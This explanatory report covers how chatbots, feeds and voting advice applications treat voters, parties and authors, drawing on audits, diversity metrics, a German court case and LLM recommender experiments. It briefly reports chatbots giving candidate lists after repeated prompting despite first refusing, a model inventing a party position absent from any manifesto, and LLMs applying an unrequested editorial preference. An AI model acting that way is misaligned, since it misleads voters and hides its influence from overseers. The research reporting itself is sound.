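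In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbot answers tested on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

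Other tests produced much higher error rates, partly because they used different criteria. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by Forum AI, nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. An answer can be incomplete without containing anything false, so these figures don't show that chatbots improved between May and October.

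NPR also asked five chatbots for advice on New York elections, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, in some of which the user claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, but no chatbot gave one to the independent.

The NPR and Princeton tests measured different behaviour, so NPR's result doesn't necessarily contradict the Princeton finding that ChatGPT almost never recommends a candidate. The Princeton extension sent each question without pressing for a clearer answer, so its result is a better guide to ChatGPT's first answer. NPR kept asking, which showed how easily ChatGPT's refusal can fail. OpenAI objected that NPR's approach didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be true, but a person who wants advice could easily ask a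 second time.

### Why causes are hard to find and results expire

Outside tests can identify a cause when the company lets users change the relevant setting. X lets users choose a feed and ChatGPT lets them turn off memory, so researchers could compare each service under both settings. They still couldn't see which part of X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. The Dutch and Hungarian researchers had no setting that would isolate how the chatbots treated a party.

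Sources cited by a chatbot can also help outside testers find where its errors come from. For the *Washington Post* article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. They traced many errors to websites that the chatbots had cited, some of which also appeared to contain AI-written text.

Even a well-established cause may soon stop being relevant. Both studies of X appeared in 2026, but their data come from 2023 and 2024, before X rebuilt its feed and adopted a ranker adapted from Grok. Companies also change chatbots during a campaign. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local officials (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Tests of ChatGPT's voting information from before and after that date may therefore describe different systems.

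Frequent testing can at least reveal when a system's output changes. From July 2024 until that year's US presidential election, researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen LLMs almost every day, according to Fortune (2025). They collected more than 16 million answers and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time.

### What outside tests measure that code can't

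The browser extension in the *Nature* experiment counted the conservative posts people saw. Nobody could have calculated that number from the code X had published before the experiment, because that code lacked the trained ranking model.

A complete release might not have been enough either. Morosini and colleagues point out that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what a system optimises and don't appear in any line of code. In the donated data, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as posts in the chronological one. If conservative posts attracted more reactions, a model trained to predict reactions could favour them without containing any political rule. Neither study of X establishes that this happened, but because it could, the absence of a partisan rule in the code doesn't prove that the feed is balanced.

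The same applies to chatbots. Even if a developer published an LLM's weights and every standing instruction, outsiders couldn't reproduce a particular voter's answer without that person's stored conversations. The Princeton researchers could study those answers because the voters let them ask questions from the voters' own accounts.

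## Diversity and fairness: definitions, measures and experiments

Right-leaning posts were about a fifth more common in X's algorithmic feed than in its chronological one. Whether that is unfair depends on the mix a feed ought to have. The chronological feed can't serve as the standard, because it mostly reflects whom a user already follows. Researchers and courts have proposed several standards for a fair or diverse mix, some of which are incompatible.

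### Topics, viewpoints and voices

Recommendations can cover diverse topics without offering diverse political viewpoints. For example, a news site could recommend ten articles on different subjects that quote only government ministers. Ten articles on a single pension reform could present every party's position but quote only party leaders, leaving out the migrant care workers whom the reform affects.

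In their Dagstuhl manifesto, Bernstein and colleagues treat topics, perspectives, actors, language, style and audience as separate dimensions of diversity. They see diversity as a means to ends such as tolerance and an informed public, and conclude that no single measure can be a gold standard. They also warn that maximising an arbitrary measure could fragment and polarise the news.

Computer scientists have usually used simpler measures, such as intra-list distance, which is the average difference between the articles in a list, often based on the words they contain. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls such measures descriptive and contrasts them with normative ones, which serve democratic goals such as including more voices and opinions. A site could raise its descriptive score by adding a recipe and a film review to its political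 news, without adding any political viewpoints.

### Why theories of democracy call for different mixes

The right mix of news depends on what citizens need it for. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) starts from liberal, participatory and deliberative theories of democracy.

In liberal theory, citizens' main political task is to vote, and they decide for themselves what else they want to know. A recommender may therefore show them cat videos and celebrity news, as long as they learn enough before an election to choose a party. It must not deliberately exclude any opinion, but Helberger finds no duty to represent all opinions equally, so it may give popular ones more prominence.

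Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, work out what the other theories require of a recommender. In participatory theory, citizens should take an active part in public life, so everyone should learn about the same main topics and see viewpoints in proportion to their weight in society. In deliberative theory, people should reach decisions by weighing arguments, and an argument isn't better because more people accept it. A deliberative recommender therefore gives opposing viewpoints equal space and favours content with a calm tone. The paper adds a critical model, which Helberger mentions only briefly. This model gives extra space to marginalised people and makes room for anger.

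| Model | Topics | Political viewpoints | Minority voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Each user's own interests | No required mix | No required share |
| Participatory | The same main topics for everyone | In proportion to their prevalence | Some prominence |
| Deliberative | The issues at the centre of public debate | Equal space | No separate requirement |
| Critical | No specific requirement | More space for less common views | High prominence |

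Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models inherently better and leave the choice to each media company. This is reasonable for a newspaper whose readers can switch to a rival, but less so for a platform with few rivals. The list of models is also open to dispute. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) criticises this debate for relying on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignoring agonism, which treats political conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of democracy.

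### Measuring a mix against a target

*Recommenders with a mission* proposed five measures, including one for the mix of viewpoints (representation) and one for the presence of people from minorities (alternative voices). The measures used different scales and mostly ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, therefore developed a common formula, which their extended *RADio* article (2024) explains in detail. It can be written as:

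D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) ÷ M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x) ÷ M(x)) )

Here x is a category such as a party, Q(x) is its share of the recommendations, P(x) is its share in the mix used for comparison, and M(x) is the average of the two. The result is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

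Suppose a site has 100 political articles, 60 about party A, 30 about party B and 10 about party C. It recommends five articles about A, three about B and two about C. With the proportional target, M is 55% for A, 30% for B and 15% for C. The expression under the root comes to 0.0155, so the divergence is 0.12. The other targets give different results for the same ten articles:

| Target | Target shares for A, B and C | Divergence, ignoring order | Divergence with A's articles first and C's last |
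|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (participatory) | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Equal (deliberative) | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Inverse (critical) | 11%, 22%, 67% | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The last column accounts for readers' tendency to look at the top of a list. RADio can give the first article a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If the site puts all five articles about A first, then those about B and finally those about C, party C's weighted share falls from 20% to about 7%.

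These scores are easy to misread because a large divergence from the available articles can mean that a recommender has made the news either more balanced or much less balanced. Compared with the site's 100 articles, a list that divided its space equally between the parties would score 0.28, while a list with nine articles about A, one about B and none about C would score 0.33. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the scores are not inherently good or bad.

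The "proportional" target usually comes from the articles a site has available, which may not reflect opinion in society. If a newsroom writes mostly about the government, a recommender that reproduces that imbalance will get a perfect score.

Averaging users' scores can also change the result. *Recommenders with a mission* accepts that one user's list needn't cover the full spectrum if all the recommendations together are balanced, but it proposes averaging the scores of individual users. Suppose half of a site's users see only party A, the other half see only party B, and the target is an equal split. The pooled recommendations match the target exactly, but each user's list has a divergence of 0.56, so the average is also 0.56.

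Minority voices are the hardest to measure. The 2020 formula divides the minority's rate of selection by the majority's. If a pool contains 100 mentions of people from minorities and 900 of other people, and the recommendations contain 20 of the first group and 80 of the second, the result is (20 ÷ 100) ÷ (80 ÷ 900) = 2.25. The minority is over-represented relative to the pool, although the paper's text describes values above 1 as under-representation. The formula also counts a hostile mention the same as a sympathetic interview.

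Applying such a measure requires deciding who belongs to a minority. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on a Microsoft News dataset, they counted a person as a minority voice if their software couldn't link that person to a Wikipedia page, which measures obscurity more than minority status. *Democratizing News Recommenders* instead uses "alternative voices" to mean how far the angles of the recommended articles differ from those in the user's reading history, so two sites could publish scores under that name that measure different things.

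### Diverse recommenders and their readers

Some recommenders use a target mix to choose articles, not just to evaluate them afterwards. *D-RDW* (2025) describes a news recommender that samples articles to match a distribution of party mentions and sentiment that its designers chose. They tested it on EB-NeRD, a Danish news dataset that mentions some parties more than others. They wanted a large divergence from that dataset, and D-RDW scored best on almost all the RADio measures. These scores show that D-RDW changed the mix, but readers also need the target shares to see in which direction.

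A good diversity score doesn't show that anyone wants to read the articles or learns from them. Lucien Heitz and colleagues tested readers' responses in a 2022 experiment with a purpose-built news app, before LLM recommenders became common. Users found diverse recommendations about as useful as ones based on their preferences. Diverse recommendations were also associated with greater tolerance of opposing views, especially among conservatives.

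A 2023 study by Heitz and colleagues used recommendations based on deliberative theory. Readers who saw more about small parties knew more about those parties' candidates, and reading intensively about a party could change readers' attitudes to its issues. The gain in knowledge supports giving small parties more space. But because reading can also change attitudes, an operator who sets a target for that space may also influence opinion, so parties have good reason to want to see the target.

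### Fairness to voters, parties and authors

A political recommender is fair to voters if it advises them equally well whatever their views or background. It is fair to authors if their age, race or other irrelevant characteristics don't affect how many people see their posts. Fairness to parties could mean applying the same rule to all of them, giving them equal visibility, or giving each visibility in proportion to its support.

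The same error can be unfair to more than one group. Gemini recommended Tisza in only one of ten runs when the test voter held exactly Tisza's positions. The party lost recommendations, and voters with those views would have got bad advice.

Equal and proportional visibility can both hold only if every party has the same support. Suppose 900 people use a VAA that recommends one party to each of them. At the last election, party A won 60% of the vote, B 30% and C 10%:

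| How the VAA assigns recommendations | Party A | Party B | Party C | Users who don't get their best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the published matching rule | 400 | 320 | 180 | 0 |
| Equal visibility | 300 | 300 | 300 | At least 120 |
| Visibility in proportion to votes | 540 | 270 | 90 | At least 140 |

Party C would get 300 recommendations under equal visibility but only 90 under proportional visibility. To reach either target, the operator would have to recommend a less suitable party to some users. Listing all three parties on the results page would make them all visible, but only one could come first.

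A low recommendation rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that a VAA or chatbot is unfair to a small party. Gemini's rate for Die Linke is suspicious because it was well below the rate an open rule produced for the same voters.

### The Wahl-O-Mat's limit of eight parties

The 2019 court case over the Wahl-O-Mat's limit of eight parties per comparison depended on whether a rule that applied equally to all parties also gave them an equal chance. All 41 parties standing in Germany's European Parliament election had answered the questionnaire, according to the bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019), so every comparison left out at least 33 of them.

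Volt Deutschland, the small party that brought the case, won on 20 May. The Cologne court ruled that the limit violated smaller parties' constitutional right to equal opportunities, according to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019). The bpb had said it couldn't technically include significantly more parties, but the court found this "not sufficiently credible".

Stefan Marschall, whose research team at the University of Düsseldorf helps develop the Wahl-O-Mat, objected to the ruling. According to ddorf-aktuell's *HHU-Professor bedauert Abschaltung des Wahl-O-Mat*, he argued that the site included every party, preselected none and let users change their selection. On this view, the site treated the parties equally because the same limit applied to all of them.

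In practice, however, the limit affected parties very differently, because voters tend to choose those they have heard of. Suppose every user selected the same seven well-known parties and picked the eighth at random from the other 34. The seven would then appear in every comparison, and each of the others in about 3% of them. A little-known party could agree with a voter on all 38 statements and still be missing from that voter's results.

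The case ended in a settlement. In its *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2019), a reply of 21 June to a freedom of information request, the bpb put its legal costs at about €4,800 and confirmed that it had committed itself to the change. It explained that "technical" had referred to the site's concept and educational purpose, not to computing. The limit was deliberate, because the bpb had designed the Wahl-O-Mat as a source of information and didn't want it to become a tool for choosing a party.

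The agency had changed its idea of fairness before. According to the bpb's *2002 – 2021: Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*, the first Wahl-O-Mat listed only parties that were in parliament or were polling above 3%. Since 2009, every party with an approved list has been able to take part. Since summer 2019, users have been able to compare themselves with all the parties at once, choose their own selection or see only the parties in parliament.

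This gives every party a chance to come first but does not guarantee any of them a particular level of visibility. Users can still choose to see only the parliamentary parties, but the site no longer forces them to exclude any party.

### How language models choose whose posts to recommend

Berdoz and colleagues use a list of requirements for VAAs that includes a simple idea of fairness, ignoring everything about a candidate except their positions. Applying this idea to authors would mean hiding their age, race and gender from the recommender. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) found that hiding these characteristics doesn't make a language model's choices neutral.

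#### The experiment

The researchers used 10,000 posts on X by 1,000 people who had reported their age, gender, race, ideology and five other characteristics in a YouGov survey. Many earlier studies inferred such details from posts or profiles. That can be circular, because the same wording may lead a classifier to label an author as old and the recommender to select the post.

Pagan and colleagues sorted the posts by date into 100 pools of 100 and had each model choose ten posts from each pool. They varied three things:

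- **The model:** OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- **The objective:** a neutral request to rank the posts, or a request for posts that were of general interest, popular, engaging, informative or controversial.
- **The information:** the text alone; the text with data about the account, such as its number of followers; the text with likes and reposts; the text with both kinds of data; or all of this plus the nine characteristics from the survey.

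This gave 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 combinations. Every combination used the same 100 pools, so differences in the posts can't explain differences between the results.

#### Preferences that nobody requested

When the models received the neutral request and only the text of the posts, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they recommended than among those they rejected. They also selected longer, more negative and more opinionated posts more often, and tended to leave out posts that mentioned other users.

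These preferences affected which authors became visible. The table shows each group's share of the recommended posts minus its share of the rejected ones, when the models saw only the text:

| Authors | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | +3.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | −2.7 |
| Left-leaning | +3.8 |
| Centrist | −4.9 |
| Centre-right | −2.4 |
| Right-leaning | +2.6 |
| Black | −1.6 to −2.7, depending on the model |

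For example, if centrists had written 30% of the rejected posts, they would have written only about 25% of the recommended ones. The gender results varied more between models. Claude and Gemini favoured posts by men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured posts by women.

The age gap is the easiest to explain. News and social concerns made up 15.3% of posts by authors aged 18–24 and 48.7% of posts by those aged 65 or over. A model that favours such posts will also favour older authors, even if it is given no information about their age.

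Topic, length, tone and the other features the researchers measured account for only part of the differences. Before they controlled for these features, 78 links between a model's choices and an author's characteristics were statistically significant. Afterwards, the median link was about a third weaker and 25 were no longer significant. Claude's and Gemini's preference for right-leaning authors lost significance, while all three models still significantly favoured left-leaning authors. The disadvantage for Black authors remained significant only in Claude. The remaining differences may reflect features of language that the researchers did not measure, or the models may have been responding to clues to the authors' identity.

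#### Objectives, likes and disclosed identities

The objective had a large effect. Men's advantage reached 11.5 points when the researchers requested controversial posts, but was almost zero for popular or engaging posts. The age gap changed direction between the popular and controversial objectives. No wording consistently removed the differences, and one that reduced a gap for some authors could leave another gap unchanged.

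Giving the models likes and reposts generally widened the existing gaps, though older authors lost some of their advantage. Even with text alone, the recommended authors averaged about 57,000 followers, compared with 6,300 for the rejected ones. Adding likes and reposts raised the average for recommended authors to about 116,000. A few very large accounts can pull these averages up, but the models clearly used the attention that posts had already received.

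Once the models had the text and the engagement data, adding the authors' characteristics had comparatively little effect, except under the informative objective, where it had slightly more effect than adding the engagement data. Forbidding operators to give a model these characteristics would still prevent some direct discrimination, but most of the inequality in this experiment had other sources.

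#### What the results can support

The authors were older and more centrist than X's users as a whole, and some groups were very small. Only 17 authors were Asian, so the finding that all three models favoured them is weak. The models chose from fixed pools with no information about the reader, whereas a real feed also depends on the reader's history. All three models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to X's current feed.

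The experiment is stronger evidence that models can follow a hidden editorial policy when given a neutral instruction. An editor might have good reasons to prefer serious news, and could defend the extra visibility for older authors as a consequence. But the researchers had told the models only to rank the posts, and had to compare thousands of choices to discover the preference for news.

### When outputs are enough and when the model must be open

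An operator can meet some diversity and fairness goals without understanding the model. If a news site publishes a target for each party's share of its political recommendations, an auditor can count the recommended articles and compare the shares with the target, whether a formula or a language model chose the articles. Measuring the outputs is also the best way to find gaps between groups of authors, because often no rule in the code corresponds to those gaps.

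The auditor still needs data that outsiders seldom have. To study exposure to political viewpoints, Bernstein and colleagues would request the articles, any viewpoint labels and the labelling method, a representative sample of users' behaviour, and a record of how the site presented each article. They would collect this from several news organisations over the same period. Without the articles a site could have recommended, an auditor can't tell whether the recommender left a party out or the newsroom didn't cover it.

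Setting a goal is harder with a language model than with D-RDW. D-RDW's designers can state the share they want for each party, and a party can object to that number. An instruction to "give readers a balanced selection" contains no number, and Pagan and colleagues' results suggest that its effects would depend on the model and the exact wording. An operator could correct the selection afterwards with a published quota. People could then challenge the final mix, but they would still not know which content the model tended to select before the correction.

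An operator that aims to promote minority voices has to define who counts as a minority, so publishing its results is not enough. *Recommenders with a mission* requires both this definition and the way the algorithm uses it to be "fully transparent and auditable". The RADio test, for example, counted mainly people without a Wikipedia page, and a site that did the same could report excellent figures for minority voices if it didn't have to disclose its definition.

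Whether a party has an equal opportunity to be recommended also depends on the rule, since a party can have that opportunity and still suit very few voters. In August 2019, the bpb gave the Wahl-O-Mat's complete source code to people who requested it, though its *Auskunft* of 19 August denied them the right to republish it. They could check that the program treated every party the same.

Nobody could have checked this from users' results, because the bpb collects no personal data from them and so can't analyse what individual users were recommended. An outsider who wants to know how often the Wahl-O-Mat ranks each party first has to run the published rule on survey or simulated answers.

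## Designs that add a language model around an open model, and how voters respond

An outsider can run a published matching rule on simulated voters, using a language model to generate their answers. Bachmann and colleagues used GPT-4 answers to prepare an adaptive questionnaire before it had any real users. Other researchers use language models to search party manifestos or to help voters understand a questionnaire. In some of these designs, an open formula still ranks the candidates or parties, but the language model can influence its inputs.

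### Using GPT-4 to choose the questions

Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* that about 76% of Smartvote's users don't finish the questionnaire and 34% answer fewer than 30 of the 75 questions. An adaptive questionnaire is designed to get as much information as possible from each answer. Flanigan and Volić describe a trade-off between how much a voter has to answer and how accurate the recommendation is.

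The 2025 experiment with GPT-4 worked as follows:

1. **Generate answers.** The prompt told GPT-4 that it was a member of one of eight Swiss parties and asked it to rate its agreement with each Smartvote question from 0 to 100. Fifty repetitions per party produced 400 artificial candidates and 30,000 answers, of which only 109 were unusable.
2. **Train the spatial model.** The researchers fitted the model to these answers instead of real ones.
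3. **Choose a question.** The model asked whichever question had the highest Gini impurity, a measure of uncertainty.
4. **Learn from real voters.** After every five voters, the researchers retrained the model with the new answers. In some versions they also removed some of GPT-4's answers each time.
5. **Recommend candidates.** When a voter stopped, the software filled in the missing answers and recommended the 36 nearest real candidates.

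The formula for Gini impurity is:

G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the voter will agree with a question. If p is 95% for one question and 55% for another, the scores are 0.095 and 0.495. The voter gets the second question because its answer is harder to predict.

#### A head start for the first voters

The researchers simulated the questionnaire using the real answers of 1,000 Smartvote users in Zurich. They defined accuracy as the share of the 36 recommended candidates who would also have been recommended if the voter had answered all 75 questions.

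With 30 answers per voter, a model with no prior training data was 24.8% accurate for its first users, or about 9 of the 36 candidates. Training it first on GPT-4's raw answers raised accuracy to 42.3%. The best version reached 43.2%, or about 16 candidates. For that version, the researchers exaggerated the differences between parties in GPT-4's answers and combined the results into 1,200 artificial voters, using the parties' real vote shares as a guide.

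Even with this head start, more than half of the first users' recommended candidates were wrong by the paper's own standard. The advantage was also temporary, because the cold-start model learned from each new voter:

| Questions each voter answers | Voters needed to catch up in predicting missing answers | Voters needed to catch up in recommending candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 895 | 290 |
| 30 | 175 | 485 |
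| 45 | 85 | 175 |

The cold-start model predicted missing answers as well as the other model after collecting roughly 4,500 answers in total, regardless of how many each voter gave. The pattern was less regular for recommendations. With only five answers per voter, neither model could identify the right candidates well, so the gap between them was smaller to begin with.

Smartvote would gain little from this method. The Zurich data cover 25,783 voters, and the advantage would be gone before 2% of them had finished. Smartvote also has the real candidates' answers before any voter arrives, and the researchers' benchmark was a model trained on those answers. GPT-4's answers would be more useful for a VAA that covers only a few parties, or for a wiki survey such as Polis, where participants react to one another's statements and there may be no earlier data.

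#### What GPT-4 got wrong

GPT-4's average answer was within one standard deviation of the real candidates' average for 85.3% of the questions. For six of the eight parties, its answers were also closer to the party's average than a typical candidate's were. But this comparison favors GPT-4, because real candidates disagree with their parties on some issues, while GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers each time. The distance from the party average varied about four times as much among real candidates as among artificial ones. Even the highest temperature setting didn't produce a realistic range of views.

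The answers were also too moderate, most clearly for the liberal FDP. GPT-4's answers also did not clearly separate the Social Democrats from the Greens. Its answers as a Social Democrat were closer to the real Green average in 63% of cases, and 87% of real Social Democratic candidates were closer to its version of the Greens than to its version of their own party. The real parties are also similar, but GPT-4's answers did not reflect that Social Democratic candidates are slightly further from the centre and unusually united.

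#### Whether the bias can persist

GPT-4's answers may still have an influence after real answers replace them, because they also affect which real answers the model collects. If GPT-4 wrongly gives the Social Democrats and the Greens the same position on a question that divides them, the model may predict a left-wing voter's answer with high confidence, select a different question, and so collect few answers that could correct the mistake.

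The simulation shows that early training can have a lasting effect on the choice of questions. In one version, all of GPT-4's answers were gone after 50 voters, yet after 1,000 voters no more than 71% of each voter's questions matched those in the cold-start version. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the model converts graded answers to "yes" or "no" at random. Bachmann and colleagues regard the difference as a benefit because the pre-trained model later made better predictions, but a model that predicts better on average can still be worse for one party's supporters.

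They tested for one kind of bias by measuring how far the recommended candidates were from the centre of the political map. The table shows how much closer to the centre these candidates were than the ones each voter would have got after answering every question. On the same scale, voters' recommendations based on all their answers ranged from about 4 to 74.

| Questions answered | Cold start | GPT-4's 400 candidates | GPT-4's party averages | 1,200 blended voters |
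|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 17.9 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 18.7 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| 45 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

The paper concludes that GPT-4's answers did not increase this bias compared with a cold start. That is true of the blended voters with 15 or more questions, but with five or ten, every GPT-4 version favoured moderate candidates more than the cold start did. The version that used party averages did so at every questionnaire length. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that more complex biases may exist. An obvious next test is to count how many recommendations each party, especially the Social Democrats, gains or loses.

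#### What outsiders can recompute

An auditor can check this system without understanding GPT-4, because GPT-4 contributes only a fixed table of answers, which the researchers have published with their code. The auditor can compare every entry with the real candidates' answers, replace the ones that look wrong and run the simulation again. GPT-4 has no influence on the recommendations for a voter who answers all 75 questions, because the distance formula then needs no predicted answers. For other voters, an explanation has to include the predicted answers as well as the ones they gave.

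### Chatbots that search party documents

VotingAid and Electify let German voters ask about any issue they like. Like Wahl.Chat, both use a language model to write answers from passages in the parties' manifestos. To find these passages, the systems convert the manifestos and the voter's question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and look for the closest match. Voters can inspect the source text, but neither system has an open matching rule.

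In *VotingAid*, Mahn and Abbas describe a system where voters enter a topic and their opinion on it. GPT-4o mini compares the opinion with retrieved passages, and the site lists the parties with a match percentage for each and links to the relevant manifesto chapters. In the paper's example, a voter who wants the state to support renewable energy gets a 100% match with both the Greens and Die Linke.

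A reader can open the chapters but can't recompute the 100%, because Mahn and Abbas give no formula for it. VotingAid offers a button that repeats the analysis, to reassure users that the result is objective, but a model that gives the same answer again may be repeating a mistake. The public code doesn't include the manifesto database. Mahn and Abbas say that VotingAid retrieves party positions accurately, but they report no accuracy figures and leave user evaluation for future work.

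*Electify*, by Liedl, Neifer and Nowak, takes a more cautious approach by summarising each party's position and leaving voters to decide which they prefer. The parties appear in random order, and voters can hide the party names until they have read the summaries. Each summary links to the manifesto page, and voters can read the exact passages the model received. About 6,000 people used Electify before the 2024 European Parliament election, and it cost around €100 to run.

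The developers found that a language model tended to invent a position when the manifesto didn't contain one. They asked an early version whether the state should ban linting tools, which check the style of computer code. No manifesto mentioned these tools, but the model produced a party position with reasons about personal development. Stricter instructions reduced such inventions but made the model refuse more questions. The developers chose a prompt with which it refused about 15% of questions.

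They also tested Electify on Wahl-O-Mat statements, using a second language model to sort its answers into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The answers matched the parties' own 91% of the time, compared with 77% without the instruction to refuse. If the 91% covers only the statements Electify answered, and it refused 15% of the Wahl-O-Mat statements too, it got about 77% of all the statements right, about the same as without the instruction. The refusals would then have removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers without adding correct ones. That would be an improvement, because voters may never notice a false answer and can look up a missing one themselves.

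Electify's developers report a "faithfulness" score of 99%, which measures how much of an answer the retrieved passages support. The score doesn't measure how faithfully the answer explains a recommendation, and a summary could score 100% and still mislead voters if the search missed the most important passage. An outsider with the manifestos, settings and embedding model can repeat the search and look for such omissions, but can't recompute how the language model summarised the passages.

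These systems also introduce errors that a fixed questionnaire doesn't have. Liedl and colleagues note that the style of a question affects its embedding, so an angry question and a neutral one on the same subject may retrieve different passages. Electify did worse for parties with more polarising content, and its developers couldn't tell whether the search or the language model was the cause.

### A chatbot beside the questionnaire

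A chatbot can also explain a VAA's statements while the published rule does the matching. Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout added one to a copy of StemWijzer (*In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, 2026). Voters could click a button to see the meaning of a term, the current situation, or the main arguments on each side. They could also type a question, and software trained to recognise common questions selected an answer the researchers had written in advance.

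Liebrecht explains in Univers' *Asking AI which political party to vote for?* that this chatbot is meant to inform voters, not advise them. Because people write all its answers, it can't invent a policy. An outsider can recompute the match and could check every answer if the researchers published the full set. The remaining risk is that the software selects the wrong answer to a typed question or finds none.

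A chatbot that writes its own answers can respond to more questions but is harder to control. *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026) describes one that Dieing built with filters to block requests for its political opinion or a voting recommendation, though the filters still needed work.

Either kind of chatbot can affect the recommendation without changing the formula, because an explanation may change how the voter answers. In a 30-statement VAA that counts agreements, changing one answer from "agree" to "disagree" can take a point from one party and give it to another, shifting the gap between them by 6.7 percentage points. An auditor who recomputed the match from the voter's final answers would find no error, even if a slanted explanation had caused the change, and would also need the conversation to detect the explanation's influence.

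A good explanation can also make the recommendation more accurate. Voters who don't understand a statement often choose "neutral" or "no opinion" as if the two meant the same. StemWijzer compares neutral answers with the parties' positions but leaves out "no opinion", so a confused voter who chooses "neutral" can be counted as agreeing with a neutral party. Kamoen and colleagues found that people with the chatbot gave fewer "neutral" and fewer "no opinion" answers.

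However, a chatbot may not be the best way to provide this help. Another of their experiments compared the chatbot with buttons that opened similar information on the page. Voters requested information more often from the buttons and rated both versions about equally. *From Buttons to Bots* (2026) compared a basic VAA with three versions that offered more information, on computers and on phones. All three reduced neutral and "no opinion" answers, and people again requested more information from buttons than from the chatbot. Fixed text behind a button is also easier to audit, because every voter sees the same words.

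### What voters and politicians want explained

Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, studied what voters think of a chatbot that replaces the questionnaire. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany used a chatbot based on GPT-4o. It answered their questions, asked for their views on up to ten policy statements and then ranked the parties. It had no document search and no published matching rule. The researchers later interviewed ten participants.

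When participants could ask anything, 31% of their messages were about a particular party and 23% about a political topic. They liked asking what a term meant and getting a short comparison of two parties. One interviewee described the Wahl-O-Mat's results as "a wall of text", and another looked only at the percentages.

In the interviews, people wanted evidence that they could trust the chatbot's answers, and nine of the ten asked for references to sources. Some wanted to know what the model had learned from and who was behind the chatbot, and one suggested that an independent company check and certify its neutrality. Several of these requests are closer to observability than to explanation.

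Politicians have a different interest, because a chatbot may describe their party to thousands of voters. van Veggel and colleagues held 20 interviews in two large Dutch municipalities, 18 with representatives of local parties and two with municipal registrars. They asked about five kinds of chatbot that could accompany a VAA:

| How the chatbot answers | Reaction |
|---|---|
| Buttons lead to answers written by people | Positive in 18 of the 20 interviews |
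| AI recognises a typed question and selects an answer written by people | Positive in 70% of the interviews that covered it |
| An LLM combines passages written by people | Positive in about half of the interviews |
| An LLM writes answers from a chosen set of documents | Positive in most of the interviews that covered it |
| An LLM writes answers without restrictions | Opposed in 16 of the 20 interviews |

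Interviewees brought up the accuracy of generated answers in all 20 interviews, the need to show sources in 13, and the difficulty of controlling a black box in eight. In 13 interviews, they also wanted parties to write their own positions instead of having AI extract them from manifestos, partly because a manifesto may not address every statement in a VAA. Writing the positions also benefits parties, and one politician acknowledged this by calling the texts an opportunity to "campaign a little".

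Even answers written by people involve political choices. The Tilburg chatbot presented the arguments parties used most often, with the same number for each side. Some politicians objected that this would always leave out the arguments of more extreme parties. Others wanted both sides to have the same number of lines as well, in case a longer list looked more convincing.

### Whether explanations improve understanding

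People who used Zhu and colleagues' chatbot generally thought they had learned something, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. The odds of reporting a larger gain were about twice as high for people without a degree as for those with a master's or higher. This seems to support the argument that chatbots can help voters whom VAAs serve badly. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test what participants knew.

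In an experiment with 93 students before the 2023 Dutch election, Kamoen and colleagues compared a plain voting advice application with one that included a chatbot. Students who had the chatbot felt better informed but did no better on factual questions. A second experiment, with 144 people from more varied backgrounds, largely repeated these results. An earlier study by Kamoen and Liebrecht found a gain in factual knowledge, but the two versions it compared also differed in layout, and it took place outside an election campaign.

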